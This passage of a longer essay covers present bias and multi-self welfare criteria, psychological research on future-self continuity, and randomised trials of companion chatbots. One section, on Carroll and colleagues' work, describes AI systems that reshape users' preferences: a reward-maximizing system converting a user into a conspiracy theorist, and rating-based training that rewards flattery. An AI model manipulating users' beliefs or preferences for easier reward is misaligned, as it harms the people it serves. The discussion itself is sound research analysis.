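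Present bias means giving extra weight to the current period over all later ones. Someone may prefer one apple today to two tomorrow, but prefer two apples in a year and a day to one apple in a year. When the year is up, they will want to reverse their plan. According to *Who Are I* (2021), economists have known of this since at least the 1950s, when Robert Strotz wrote about it.

The simplest version of the model uses a single number, β (beta), between 0 and 1. Each self values its own period fully and each later period at the fraction β. Suppose that β is 0.5 and that the selves don't care about past periods. Every self but the last can indulge, which adds 6 units of pleasure now and removes 8 in the next period. The choosing self counts only half of the later loss, so indulging seems to be worth 6 − 4 = +2. Every self that can indulge therefore does, whatever it expects the others to do.

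If there are n selves, the first period brings +6 and the last brings −8. Each period in between brings −2, because that period's self gains 6 from indulging and loses 8 from the previous self's indulgence. The first self values everything after its own period at half, so its total is 6 − (n − 2) − 4, or 4 − n. The table gives each self's total by its own valuation. If no self indulged, each total would be 0.

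| Number of selves | First self | Second self | Third self | Fourth self | Fifth self |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +2 | −8 | | | |
| 3 | +1 | −6 | −8 | | |
| 4 | 0 | −7 | −6 | −8 | |
| 5 | −1 | −8 | −7 | −6 | −8 |

A long enough habit is bad even for the self that starts it, because that self gets 2 from its own indulgence but loses 1 for every later indulgence it foresees. With three selves, the first gains 1 from the habit and the others lose, so the Pareto criterion does not rank indulging against abstaining. With four, the first self breaks even and the other three lose, so the criterion ranks abstaining as better. With five, every self is better off abstaining.

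The selves would still not abstain if left to themselves, because each would do best to indulge while the others abstained. Mill's factory workers face the same problem, since each would gain most by working longer while the others kept to a nine-hour day. The selves need something that binds all of them, including the first.

A single indulgence, by contrast, gives the first self +2 and the second −8 and leaves everyone else unaffected, so the criterion doesn't rank it as better or worse, however many selves there are. If the companion user's nights resemble the example, a limit that covers every night could be better for all her selves, including tonight's. But at midnight on Wednesday she is asking for one exception, and an assistant can't use the criterion to decide whether to grant it, or whether to grant the novelist's single request for praise.

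If the selves are separate parties, the indulgence is no longer self-regarding, so Mill's harm principle does not rule out interference. However, stopping the first self would leave it worse off by 2, and the Pareto criterion does not allow a larger gain to one party to outweigh a smaller loss to another. So although the model avoids Mill's objection to paternalism, the criterion almost never supports interference in one-off cases.

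### How many selves it takes

Behavioural economists often judge a person's choices by the preferences of the earliest self, who makes plans before any temptation arrives. Critics ask why those preferences should bind the later selves. Caliendo and Findley (2015), in *Commitment and Welfare*, answer that the later selves may be better off under the first self's plan than without it.

In their first model, a tree bears one fruit each period, which the person can eat unripe at once or leave to ripen for one more period. The earliest self wants to wait for every fruit, but each self is too impatient when its own turn comes. Two periods are never enough for every self to prefer the patient plan, but three are enough if ripe fruit tastes twice as good and β is 0.4. If β is 0.1, it takes eleven. If ripening improves the taste by only a third, the minimums rise to six and twenty-nine.

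Caliendo and Findley explain the threshold by how much power each self has. When there are few selves, one of them can push the outcome close to what it wants, but when there are many, none gets much of what it wants, so it is easier to find a plan they all prefer. The gains can still be very unequal. In one version of their second model, in which a person has a week to eat a cake, the first day's self would give up 0.85% of the cake to have the plan enforced, while the seventh day's self would give up 6.6%.

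Unanimity depends on the early selves caring about the later ones. Caliendo and Findley note that if each self cared only about its own period, any change would hurt at least one of them, and the criterion could never favour commitment. In the indulgence example, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the number of selves required from four to twenty-eight. So the criterion protects later selves least when earlier selves care least about them, which is when a paternalist would most want to restrain the earlier selves.

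Whether abstaining is better for every self also depends on what the early selves care about. In the β model, the first self counts later pleasures and pains but not how its later selves will feel about their own futures. Galperti and Strulovici (2013), in *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, argue that a consistently forward-looking person must take account of their later selves' overall well-being. If the first of three selves gives half weight to the overall well-being of each of the other two, its total from the habit falls from +1 to −1. Abstaining is then better for all three, even though the pleasures and costs are unchanged.

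The threshold therefore shows that selves who disagree about the best plan can still all prefer one plan to what they would do on their own. We can't use it to work out how many late nights would make a real person's habit bad for all her selves without knowing her β, how long "now" lasts for her, and whether one late night makes the next more tempting, which the example assumes it does not. The selves can also divide differently when a person discounts some goods faster than others, with the early selves preferring a planner's allocation and the later ones preferring the market allocation.

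### People who misjudge their later selves

The Pareto criterion is more useful when people can adjust their behaviour by degrees. In the example with three selves, it did not rank full indulgence against abstaining. But if the first self cuts its indulgence by a fifth and the second by half, the three selves' totals change from +1, −6 and −8 to +1.1, −5.4 and −4, which is better for all three.

Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis (2020) prove in *Liberal parentalism* that if people correctly foresee how their preferences will change, and can vary their choices by small amounts, there is almost always some intervention that every self would welcome. The exceptions, such as people whose preferences do not change, disappear if their preferences shift slightly.

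In the paper's example, a child has three days to finish a chore of size 3, and the work becomes more tiring the more he does in a day. He is present-biased and knows it, and if left alone he does about 0.65 on the first day, 0.78 on the second and 1.57 on the third. A parent who had him do 0.78, 0.83 and 1.39 would leave him better off on the first and third days and no worse off on the second. A parent who maximized his average well-being would spread the work more evenly, but the child would object on the second day.

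Now suppose that on the first day he wrongly believes his present bias will vanish overnight. He does 0.6 and expects to do 1.2 on each of the other days, though he will actually leave 1.6 for the last. No intervention can satisfy the criterion, because the first day's self compares each one with a future that won't happen. Even telling him the truth fails, because it makes him feel worse that day.

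An assistant that had to satisfy the criterion measured this way could not tell the companion user that she was unlikely to cut down next month as she expects, because the news would disappoint her tonight. This seems a good reason to measure each self's position by what will actually happen to it. Heifetz and colleagues still measure by the child's own expectations, but they relax the requirement so that the parent may choose the plan that minimizes the largest disappointment on any day. With that plan, the selves on the first two days of the example each lose 0.04, and the self on the third day gains 0.33.

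### Whether inherited harm counts

Asheim (2008), in *Procrastination, partial naivete, and behavioral welfare analysis*, objects to comparing a self left with the harm from an earlier indulgence with a self that is not. By that comparison, a person's selves conflict even when the person has no present bias. Someone who values all periods equally chooses sensibly in accepting 5 units of displeasure tomorrow for 6 units of pleasure today, but tomorrow's self is still 5 units worse off.

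Asheim proposes comparing plans at each point of decision, taking the past as fixed. One plan is better than another if it is at least as good from every such point onwards and better from some. This can reverse the verdict, as it does in the example with four selves. Indulging from now on is worth 0 to the first self, +1 to the second and +2 to the third, and the last has no decision to make, so the habit of indulging is better than abstaining under Asheim's rule.

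The rule makes sense for advising someone about what to do next, since nobody can choose a different past. But it leaves out the 8 units that each self inherits from the one before, which is the harm that the idea of an internality was meant to capture. So a defender of later selves can't use the rule to judge how earlier selves treated them.

Asheim's own application is to procrastination. Doing a task lowers a person's utility by 1 at once and raises it by 5 in the next period. The person's β is 0.5, and they also discount the future by a fifth per period. Doing the task now is worth 1 to them, doing it next period is worth 1.2, and doing it the period after that is worth 0.96. Each self therefore wants to put the task off exactly once. People who foresee this do the task with probability one half in each period, and their prospects are worth 1. People who think there is at least an even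 chance that their present preferences will last put the task off every time and get nothing.

Under Asheim's rule, failing to foresee their own bias makes people worse off. A device that let people commit to doing the task next period would raise the value to 1.2 at every point where the task was still undone. Asheim adds that later regret about the commitment is irrelevant if all the selves up to the moment of committing agreed to it. The companion user's annoyance at midnight on Wednesday would therefore not count against the limit she set on Sunday.

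### Compensation between selves

Economists have several ways to rank outcomes that the Pareto criterion leaves unranked. The most common is to compare long-run utility by setting β to 1. A single indulgence then counts as a mistake, because its harm of 8 exceeds its benefit of 6. Asheim observes that this approach either treats present bias as a defect or gives all the authority to a self who exists before there is anything to decide.

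Early selves do not always plan wisely, either. Rasmusen imagines someone who commits to climbing Everest without oxygen next year so he can boast about it at a party tonight. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) reports the known result that requiring people never to revise their plans, together with some mild conditions, also binds all later selves to the first period's preferences.

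Rasmusen instead considers the Kaldor-Hicks criterion, under which a change is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they actually pay. In the indulgence example, the first self needs at least 2 to give up its pleasure, and the second would pay up to 8 to avoid the cost. If the second pays 5, the first values the payment at only 2.5, because it gives half weight to the second self's loss, but that is still more than 2. Both would gain, so abstaining passes the test. A person can make something like this payment by skipping the indulgence and spending a little of tomorrow's money today.

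Rasmusen's main case is smoking by someone who cannot borrow. A ban passes the test if the later harm exceeds the earlier pleasure by more than the rate of interest, even if the smoker has no present bias. But the result changes with the smoker's finances. Someone who is already saving has chosen to leave money for later and does not want it back, so without present bias the later self can offer nothing the earlier self would accept. If the first self has borrowed and spent everything, the later selves are too poor to pay for protection.

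These results make compensation a poor test of what people owe their later selves. A young man who has already spent his older self's money should not be freer to damage that self's lungs. The compensation is also hypothetical, so a smoker who obeys the ban loses the pleasure and is paid nothing. Rasmusen also has doubts about the criterion, and prefers to ask how much each side would pay an outsider for the outcome it prefers.

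Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, object that the Pareto criterion leaves too many outcomes unranked and that long-run utility can go against the selves' unanimous preferences. (This cannot happen in the indulgence example, where long-run utility is a positively weighted sum of the selves' own totals.) Peitler and Schlag want a rule that always gives an answer, so they score each party's worst available option as 0 and its best as 1, then add up the scores.

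With only two options, Peitler and Schlag's rule amounts to a majority vote. A single indulgence produces a tie, because the rule converts both the first self's 2 and the second's 8 to 1. With three selves, abstaining from the habit wins by two to one. Peitler and Schlag also offer a version that scores each option against every conceivable alternative, so that a slight preference counts for less than a strong one. This version would probably favour the second self, but someone has to decide which alternatives are conceivable.

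The difficulties grow when several people, each with several selves, share resources. Bade and Segal-Halevi (2023), in *Fairness for multi-self agents*, call a division unambiguously fair if it is fair according to every self of every person. Two people can nearly always divide resources efficiently so that no self of either envies the other's share, but for some larger groups no such division exists.

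### The dessert recipe

An assistant that could act only when the result was a Pareto improvement would be nearly useless. Suppose a user asks for a chocolate cake recipe. She will enjoy the cake tonight and feel a little sluggish tomorrow. Tomorrow's self would be slightly worse off than without the cake, so the assistant would have to refuse. It would also have to refuse to find her a late film on a weekday, because she would be tired the next day.

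The result depends on the baseline, meaning what the user would do without the assistant. If she would otherwise find a recipe elsewhere in two minutes, she will eat the cake anyway, so the assistant only saves her time and the request harms none of her selves. Developers who adopted the criterion would have to predict this baseline for each user, and the more easily users could get something elsewhere, the more the assistant could give them.

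Saving for old age raises the same problem. Suppose that putting money aside costs a worker 5 now and brings 8 later. With a β of 0.5, the early self values this at −1. Introducing a law that made him save would hurt that self, and abolishing such a law would hurt the older self, so neither change would be a Pareto improvement. The criterion therefore favours whatever arrangement is already in place. Heifetz and colleagues make the related point that parents who could intervene and choose not to are also making a decision.

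The saver's trust is hard to rank under the Pareto criterion because it may leave his self at fifty worse off. The criterion then gives an assistant no reason to recommend the trust, and would give a court no reason to undo it.

### When the system changes what the user wants

These models fix the selves' preferences in advance, even if the person misjudges them, but an AI system can change what its users want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, using reward functions, rules that score events by how much a person values them. In their model, a person's reward function depends on their cognitive state, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can alter that state.

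In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. The first exposure scores −100 by his original preferences, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later exposure scores +100 by his new ones. A system that maximizes the sum of these scores will convert him if it has at least three steps.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for such a system and find problems with all of them. Scoring everything by the user's original preferences can lock people in, as when a therapy chatbot keeps encouraging the unhealthy thoughts its user once endorsed. Scoring everything by the user's final preferences rewards the system for producing a user who is easy to please. Carroll and colleagues think the usual training of chatbots on human ratings resembles this second objective, because people rate an answer after reading it, when flattery may already have won them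 over. Optimizing only for the next step does not solve the problem either, since clickbait works immediately.

ParetoUD, one of the eight, is a version of the Pareto criterion. The designer first discards any policy that scores worse than inaction under at least one reward function the person could come to have. The remaining policies are "unambiguously desirable" (the UD in the name). From these, the designer picks one that cannot be improved under one reward function without scoring worse under another. The system may still influence people, but only in ways that score at least as well as inaction under all their possible reward functions.

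This gives a say to many more parties than the economists' models do. In the indulgence example, only selves who actually come to exist can object. Under ParetoUD, any version of the user that the system could produce can object, even if the system never produces it. If some course of lessons could make a pupil despise learning, a tutoring system would have to satisfy that version of the pupil too. Each reward function also covers the whole course of events, so Bob's original self can object to what happens after he has lost his original preferences.

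The rule protects Bob, because his original preferences rate conversion below inaction. But Carroll and colleagues find that in many settings inaction is the only policy that qualifies. They also point out that the same scores can describe influence that seems desirable, such as leading a user who dreads exercise to love it. ParetoUD would forbid both kinds of influence, because it uses only the scores, and the two cases differ in how the person came to change.

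Doing nothing is also hard to define for an assistant. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order some. If the assistant ignores the later message, it is enforcing the earlier instruction, which is not really inaction. The companion user's midnight request has the same structure.

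The examples are small and invented, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would fail with real users. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the designer knows every reward function and how each action would change it. They argue that this assumption strengthens their conclusion, since choosing between objectives remains difficult even for a designer who knows all this.

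Later work has focused on which preference changes a system should respect. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers people whose moral judgements shift while researchers are collecting them. If someone's later answers reflect better-formed preferences, the system should follow them, but if the person has stopped weighing all the information, it should perhaps ignore the change. Designers need to know what caused the change to tell these cases apart. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) considers changing norms across whole populations rather than single users.

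*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes that designers should aim to govern how people's preferences develop, but concedes that this aim is incomplete until someone decides which changes count as improvements. The Pareto criterion cannot be used to decide this. If the companion user comes to prefer her chatbot to her friends, that preference counts the same under the criterion whether she formed it on her own or the chatbot produced it.

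## Psychological studies of how people relate to their future selves

Anyone who argues that a later self is like another person needs to know how much people change. Psychologists have measured this, but they have more often measured how close people feel to their future selves, which they call future self-continuity. Parfit's connectedness consists of actual links, such as memories and values, so someone may feel remote from a later self who will share nearly all of their memories and values.

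### Felt connection and saving

In 2009 the psychologist Hal Hershfield and his colleagues introduced a scale of paired circles, ranging from no overlap to almost complete overlap. People choose the pair that best shows how similar they feel to themselves in ten years. Among about 150 adults in the San Francisco area, those who chose more overlap tended to have more assets. The correlation was 0.34, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one.

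Hershfield, Brimhall and Kerbel (2025), in *Exploring the distribution and correlates of future self-continuity*, looked for the same link in a 2016 survey of 6,394 people, weighted to represent American adults. One question asked how connected they were to the person they expected to be in five years, from 0 ("completely different") to 100 ("exactly the same"). The mean was 68, the median was 80 and the most common answer was 100, so most people do not see the person they will be in five years as a stranger.

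People who felt more connected to their future selves had more savings, but the link became much weaker once the researchers allowed for income, age, education and financial habits. After that adjustment, someone who scored 33 points higher on connectedness was either 3.4 or about 6.5 percentage points more likely to have at least $1,000 saved, depending on which of two inconsistent figures in the paper is used. A survey also cannot show whether feeling connected leads people to save, because having money may make the future feel more secure. The average connectedness score was 55 for people under 25, 83 for people over 75, and 56 for people with household incomes below $20,000. Some of the young and the poor may have given low answers because they hoped their lives would improve.

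*How far into the future are you still yourself?* (World Economic Forum, 2016) describes a study in which Joshua Rutt and Corinna Loeckenhoff asked people about their past and future selves, from one month to ten years away. People felt less overlap with more distant selves, and the decline was the same in both directions.

In 2011, the marketing researchers Daniel Bartels and Oleg Urminsky reported that people who feel less connected to their future selves give less weight to future rewards. In *To Know and to Care* (2015), they argued that people restrain their spending when they both value the future and notice what a purchase will cost them later. A 2026 replication by Chandler and Kline Struhl did not confirm this. Reminding people what else they could do with the money made them less willing to buy, but the effect did not depend on how connected they felt to their future selves. The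 replication counts against the 2015 claim but did not directly test the 2011 finding.

### Treating a future self as a stranger

The psychologist Emily Pronin and her colleagues went further and argued that people treat their future selves much as they treat other people, including when they make decisions for them. One of the original findings was that people who imagined a distant birthday were more likely to picture it from the outside, as if watching someone else. Adelina and Feldman (2021) got mixed results when they repeated and extended the work in Pronin and Ross's *Temporal differences in trait self-ascription* (2006).

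Brain imaging seems to support Pronin's view. *Saving for the future self* (2009), from Hershfield's group, examined a region near the front of the brain that responds differently when people judge themselves and when they judge others. The size of the difference in its activity when volunteers rated their current and future selves predicted how they chose between sooner and later rewards a week afterwards. *A test of a triadic conceptualization of future self-identification* mentions a study in which students' brain activity when they thought about their future selves closely matched their activity when they thought about a stranger, but adds that researchers dispute where in the brain this happens.

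Even if brain activity for a future self reliably matched activity for another person, there would be more than one possible explanation. *On the Role of the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex in Self-Processing* proposes that activity in a nearby region reflects how much people value information about themselves. If so, weaker activity for a future self may mean only that people care less about that self, not that they see it as someone else.

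People can also misjudge a future self who has hardly changed. University of Miami's *Why people struggle to predict their own future decisions* (2026) describes an experiment in which people made two choices in a row. At the first step, they reacted to a bad outcome that they would never accept at the second. They almost always chose correctly at the second step, but after 20 or more rounds they still had not learned to expect this. Their characters cannot have changed much between the two steps, so weak psychological links cannot explain the mistake.

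Feeling that a later self is a stranger doesn't make it a separate holder of rights, just as a father's lack of feeling for his son doesn't reduce what he owes him. Using felt connection to decide whom to protect would also be unfair. In Hershfield and colleagues' survey, the average connection score was 74 for white respondents, 57 for Hispanic respondents and 52 for Black respondents. Officials who relied on these scores would interfere more with the choices of Black and Hispanic people, and of the young and the poor. Wilkinson's principle avoids this only if officials measure how much people actually change, not how connected they feel.

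The feeling that one's future self is a different person may simply be a bias, and then the remedy is to correct it rather than to treat the future self as another party. Parfit would disagree if the psychological links to the future self really are weaker, since he thinks it can then be rational to care less about that self. But he would have to show that people's concern weakens roughly as much as those links do.

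### Conversations with a simulated older self

Researchers have tried to make people feel more connected to their future selves by showing them an older version of themselves. *Looking Back From the Future* reports that in one of Hershfield's experiments, people who saw an artificially aged photograph of themselves scored 1.1 points higher on a 7-point similarity scale than people who did not. Those who saw the aged photograph also put more of their salary into a hypothetical retirement fund.

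In *Future You*, Pataranutaporn, Winson and colleagues (2024) used a chatbot as well as a photograph. They randomly assigned people aged 18 to 30 to four groups, with 344 people in the final sample. One group answered questions about their lives and hopes, uploaded a portrait for software to age, and then talked for 10 to 30 minutes with a language model playing them at age 60. Their future self-continuity rose by 0.42 points on a 7-point scale. It rose by 0.22 points among people who only answered the questions, by 0.06 among those who talked to an ordinary assistant, and not at all among those who did neither. Answering the questions may therefore account for about half of the first group's gain.

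Anxiety also fell in the group that met their older selves, but how much they considered the future consequences of their actions did not change. The researchers took measurements immediately afterwards, so the experiment can't show how long the effects lasted. It does show that people can come to feel closer to their future selves without having much more in common with them, since half an hour of conversation can hardly change that.

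The simulated older self is also not based on any knowledge of the future. The system built it from the user's present hopes and described it as successful in the career the user wanted. Pataranutaporn and colleagues suggest that meeting it may counteract the "end-of-history illusion", the tendency to underestimate how much one will change, because users learn that their core identity can survive great changes in circumstances. But it could equally strengthen the illusion, since the older self shares the user's present values by design. If an assistant asked a simulation like this whether the saver should lock up his money, the answer would mostly reflect his views at thirty.

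*Future You* (Albrecht, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with 92 people, compared a text chatbot, a voice and a talking avatar. After seven minutes, all three had raised future self-continuity more than a neutral chatbot. The three formats did not differ significantly, but the groups were so small that the study could easily have missed a modest difference. People who found the simulation more persuasive tended to gain more (correlation 0.39). This is a reason for caution, because a simulation can be persuasive without being right about what someone will want.

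The evidence that these exercises change behaviour is weaker. Pataranutaporn and colleagues cite a study in which bank customers who saw images of their future selves were 16% more likely to contribute to a retirement account. In *Interaction with the future self in virtual reality reduces self-defeating behavior*, Van Gelder, Cornet and colleagues (2022) found that convicted offenders reported less drinking and overspending a week after meeting an avatar of their older selves. However, two preregistered replication attempts in *Letters to our Future Selves?* cast doubt on whether writing to one's future self reduces delinquent decisions or risky investments.

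In the most thorough test, *Stimulating Future-Oriented Thinking and Goal-Achievement Through the Future Self Using Virtual Reality*, Van Gelder, Tettero and colleagues (2026) assigned 321 first-year students at a Dutch university to a phone app, virtual reality or a control group that only set goals. Over three weeks, students in the first two groups interacted with versions of themselves ten years older. Their sense of connection to their future selves rose by 0.43 standard deviations relative to the control group. (About two thirds of people usually fall within one standard deviation of the average.) The virtual reality group also met more of its weekly goals. But although students felt closer to their future selves, neither the app nor virtual reality reduced self-defeating behaviour or impulsivity or improved grades. Six months later, the sense of connection had declined somewhat.

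### How much people actually change

Psychologists describe change in two main ways. Mean-level change is a change in a group's average, such as people becoming more conscientious as they age. Rank-order stability is the correlation between people's relative positions at two times. If half of a group became more outgoing and half less so, the average would stay the same while the ranks changed a great deal.

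*Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) combined eight long-running surveys of 166,971 people in four countries to study the "Big Five" traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. Between the ages of 15 and 90, average extraversion fell by 0.78 standard deviations, openness by 0.54 and neuroticism by 0.40, while conscientiousness rose by 0.48 and agreeableness by 0.22. The averages typically changed by only about 0.02 standard deviations a year.

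A researcher's blog post, Replication Index's *open soep no significant personality change over 12 years* (2019), reports no significant change in a German survey that Wright and colleagues also used. The two findings are closer than they seem, because at the average rate Wright and colleagues found, extraversion, the trait that changed most, would fall by only about an eighth of a standard deviation in twelve years.

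People's ranks relative to one another on personality traits and values change more than the group averages do. Replication Index's *personality over time a historic review* (2021) estimates a yearly rate of change in personality from early studies. *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?* followed about 200 students. For values, *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* followed a Dutch panel from 2008 to 2020, and *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, by Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, followed 270 people who were in their twenties at the start. The table gives the average correlations.

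| Interval | Personality | Values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.96 (estimate from early studies) | 0.53 (Dutch panel) |
| 3 years | 0.68 (medical students) | |
| 4 years | | 0.69, then 0.77 (young adults) |
| 6 years | 0.56 (medical students) | |
| 10 years | 0.65 (estimate from early studies) | |
| 12 years | | 0.44 (Dutch panel) |

These numbers reflect both real change and measurement error. The Dutch correlation had fallen to 0.53 after one year. Most of that drop must have come from imprecise questions or passing moods, because if real change had caused all of it and had continued at the same rate, the correlation would have been close to zero after twelve years, and it was still 0.44. Dividing 0.44 by 0.53 gives about 0.83, a rough estimate of how stable the Dutch panel's values were over the other eleven years.

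Estimates for thirty years are much less certain. If change continued at a constant rate, the correlation would be about 0.3 for personality, using the early studies, and about 0.6 for values, using the Dutch panel. But the rate is probably not constant. A meta-analysis of studies covering about 178,000 people found that people's ranks on personality traits become more stable until about age 25, after which their stability levels off. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* followed Germans from about age 21 into their forties and found that most of their values also became more stable. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* reports that values are much more stable in people who consider them highly important.

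None of these figures measures the psychological connections Parfit describes. A correlation of 0.6 describes how much people's rankings within a group have changed, and does not mean that 60% of each person remains. The questionnaires also leave out memories and intentions.

### Do people expect to change?

In 2013, Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson described the end-of-history illusion, the tendency of people to underestimate how much they will change. If the illusion is real, people have less authority to judge what their later selves will want. Wright and colleagues found something similar when they asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change over a lifetime. The respondents ranked the Big Five personality traits among the most stable, although these traits changed about as much as life satisfaction and self-esteem, or more. But the question was about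 people in general, and someone who misjudges how much the average person changes may still be right about themselves.

Expecting little change is also sometimes correct. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, adults aged 18 to 40 said they had become more open and outgoing over the past ten years but expected no change over the next ten. Their forecast for openness matches a meta-analysis, which found that openness rises until adolescence and then stays level until old age. The best test would compare each person's forecast with how they later turned out. Comparing forecasts with memories is less reliable because people may exaggerate how much they have already changed.

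### Months and decades

A companion habit can form within months, and people's personalities typically change very little in that time. At the rates above, the average on a trait would move by about a hundredth of a standard deviation in half a year, and nearly everyone would keep their place relative to others. The companion user will therefore probably be much the same person when she decides whether she regrets her late nights.

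But these are averages for ordinary life, and some experiences change people faster. *Personality Traits and Psychopathology Over the Course of Six Months* describes one meta-analysis that found significant changes in average traits during psychotherapy, and another that found patients largely keep their rank relative to one another. Both can be true if most patients change in the same direction. If hours of daily conversation with a chatbot had a comparable effect, the companion user could change more than the averages suggest. Young people's sense of identity may also be less settled than their traits. In *Identity development and the transition to adulthood under polycrisis*, measures of how young adults explored and committed to an identity correlated only 0.41 to 0.49 with the same measures a year later, although part of this apparent change must again be measurement error.

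The saver's trust could last forty years, long enough for his values and character to change considerably. But he cannot tell from the averages whether he will change a lot. At thirty he is past the age when personality becomes more settled, and if thrift is among his most important values, he has some reason to expect it to last. He has much less reason to be sure what he will want to spend the money on.

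## Randomised trials of companion and emotional chatbot use

People who talk to chatbots a lot tend to be lonelier than those who talk to them less. This does not show that chatbots cause loneliness, since lonely people have more reason to talk to one. Randomised trials avoid this problem by assigning people at random to use a chatbot or do something else. The groups then differ at the start only by chance, so a large enough difference later can be attributed to what they were assigned.

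In a randomised trial by researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, 981 people used a chatbot for four weeks (Fang, Liu et al., 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*). Some typed, some talked to a neutral voice and some talked to an engaging one. The researchers also varied whether the conversations were personal, non-personal or open-ended. They measured loneliness, contact with real people, problematic use, and emotional dependence, which means relying on a chatbot for emotional support in a way that is hard to reduce or that displaces other relationships. None of the assigned conditions had a detectable effect on any of these outcomes.

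The same trial produced a more alarming result: participants who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, whichever group they were in. This is a correlation, because participants decided for themselves how much to use it. The extra use may have harmed them, people who were already struggling may have used it more, or both. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study in four English-speaking countries in which loneliness seemed to lead to chatbot companionship and companionship to more loneliness, but that study was not randomised either.

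The trial by Fang and colleagues also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether the participants would have been better off doing something else. It suggests that voice and topic matter little over four weeks.

### Are people lonelier with a chatbot or without one?

Results depend heavily on what the comparison group does. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues (2024) had people talk to a companion chatbot every day for a week. Loneliness averaged 36.6 points before a session and was about 7.6 points lower afterwards. But it also declined over the week in a control group, and the researchers suggest that the daily check-ins alone may have made people feel cared for.

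The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial at the university in which Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks: texting a chatbot designed to be an ideal supportive friend, texting a randomly chosen fellow student, or, as a control, writing one sentence in a journal. The chatbot eased bad moods more than journaling did, but it was no better than journaling at reducing loneliness. Only the students who texted another student became less lonely. Metko mentions in a post about the trial that these pairs had first met in person, so the meeting may explain part of the effect.

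*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to use the companion chatbot Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. It found no significant difference in loneliness or social health, though with 155 people finishing, it could easily have missed a small effect. The chatbot group reported a stronger desire for company than the word-game group after one and two weeks, but the difference had gone by the third.

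In the largest trial, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026, *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*) asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The trial had 12,365 participants, according to Osmonbekov (2026, *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*). Those who talked to a chatbot became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives than the control group and ate more dinners alone, though they rated the conversations as pleasant. In their *Pre-Analysis Plan* (2026), the researchers aimed for a sample large enough to detect an effect of 0.06 standard deviations, so the harm could be statistically clear and still small for the average person.

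It is also uncertain how much of the harm came from the chatbot. Fréget and colleagues had foreseen that daily conversations about personal matters might encourage people to brood on their problems. A month of writing about worries in a diary might do the same, but the control group had no such task. The extra dinners eaten alone fit another explanation the researchers considered, that people substitute chatbots for company.

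In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day, and blocked AI websites in their browsers. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group, enough to move someone of average loneliness to about the 46th percentile. Two weeks after the trial, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a further survey. The fourteen-day group also saw more people in person, but their mood and general well-being did not measurably improve.

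The results of adding AI conversations and of removing AI thus point in the same direction. But 84% of Zhao and colleagues' participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and some of them said that without it they had asked relatives or colleagues for help instead. People who use chatbots for company might respond differently. The trial also included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which may have excluded those most attached to it.

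Very lonely people may gain more. Hedrih (2025), in *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*, reports a trial by Xinyuan Lu and Wan Guo with 120 severely lonely Chinese students. Those who used Replika were less lonely after one, three and five months than those offered the usual counselling and mental health events. However, the Replika users followed a detailed plan of conversations and psychological assessments, and probably knew that the researchers hoped the chatbot would help. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a 12-week study of 50 older people who lived alone and talked to a voice assistant twice a day. Loneliness fell in the group with the fuller routine, but both groups used the assistant, so the study does not show how they would have done without it.

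Researchers in these trials measured small average effects over a few weeks, and the companion user may be unlike the average participant. The trials therefore don't show that the chatbot will make her lonely, and a developer could not responsibly promise that it will cure her loneliness.

### Wanting more and enjoying it less

A later self might complain of more than loneliness. The companion user also suspects she would find it hard to stop.

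Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking something, which is the pleasure it gives, from wanting it, which is the urge to have it again. The two usually go together, so a person who tires of a game plays it less. But some gamblers and drug users come to want the thing more while enjoying it no more than before, or less. Pleasure then no longer explains why they keep going back, and their going back is no longer evidence, as Mill took it to be, that the activity suits them.

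The pattern still doesn't prove addiction, because people can want to do something for reasons other than enjoyment. A man may want to visit his dying father more often as the visits become sadder. So it helps to know whether people get anything besides enjoyment from the activity.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested for this pattern in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted the internal activity of a language model to make five versions, ranging from a cold, formal one to one that strongly sought a relationship by joking, claiming feelings and confiding in the user. They assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation.

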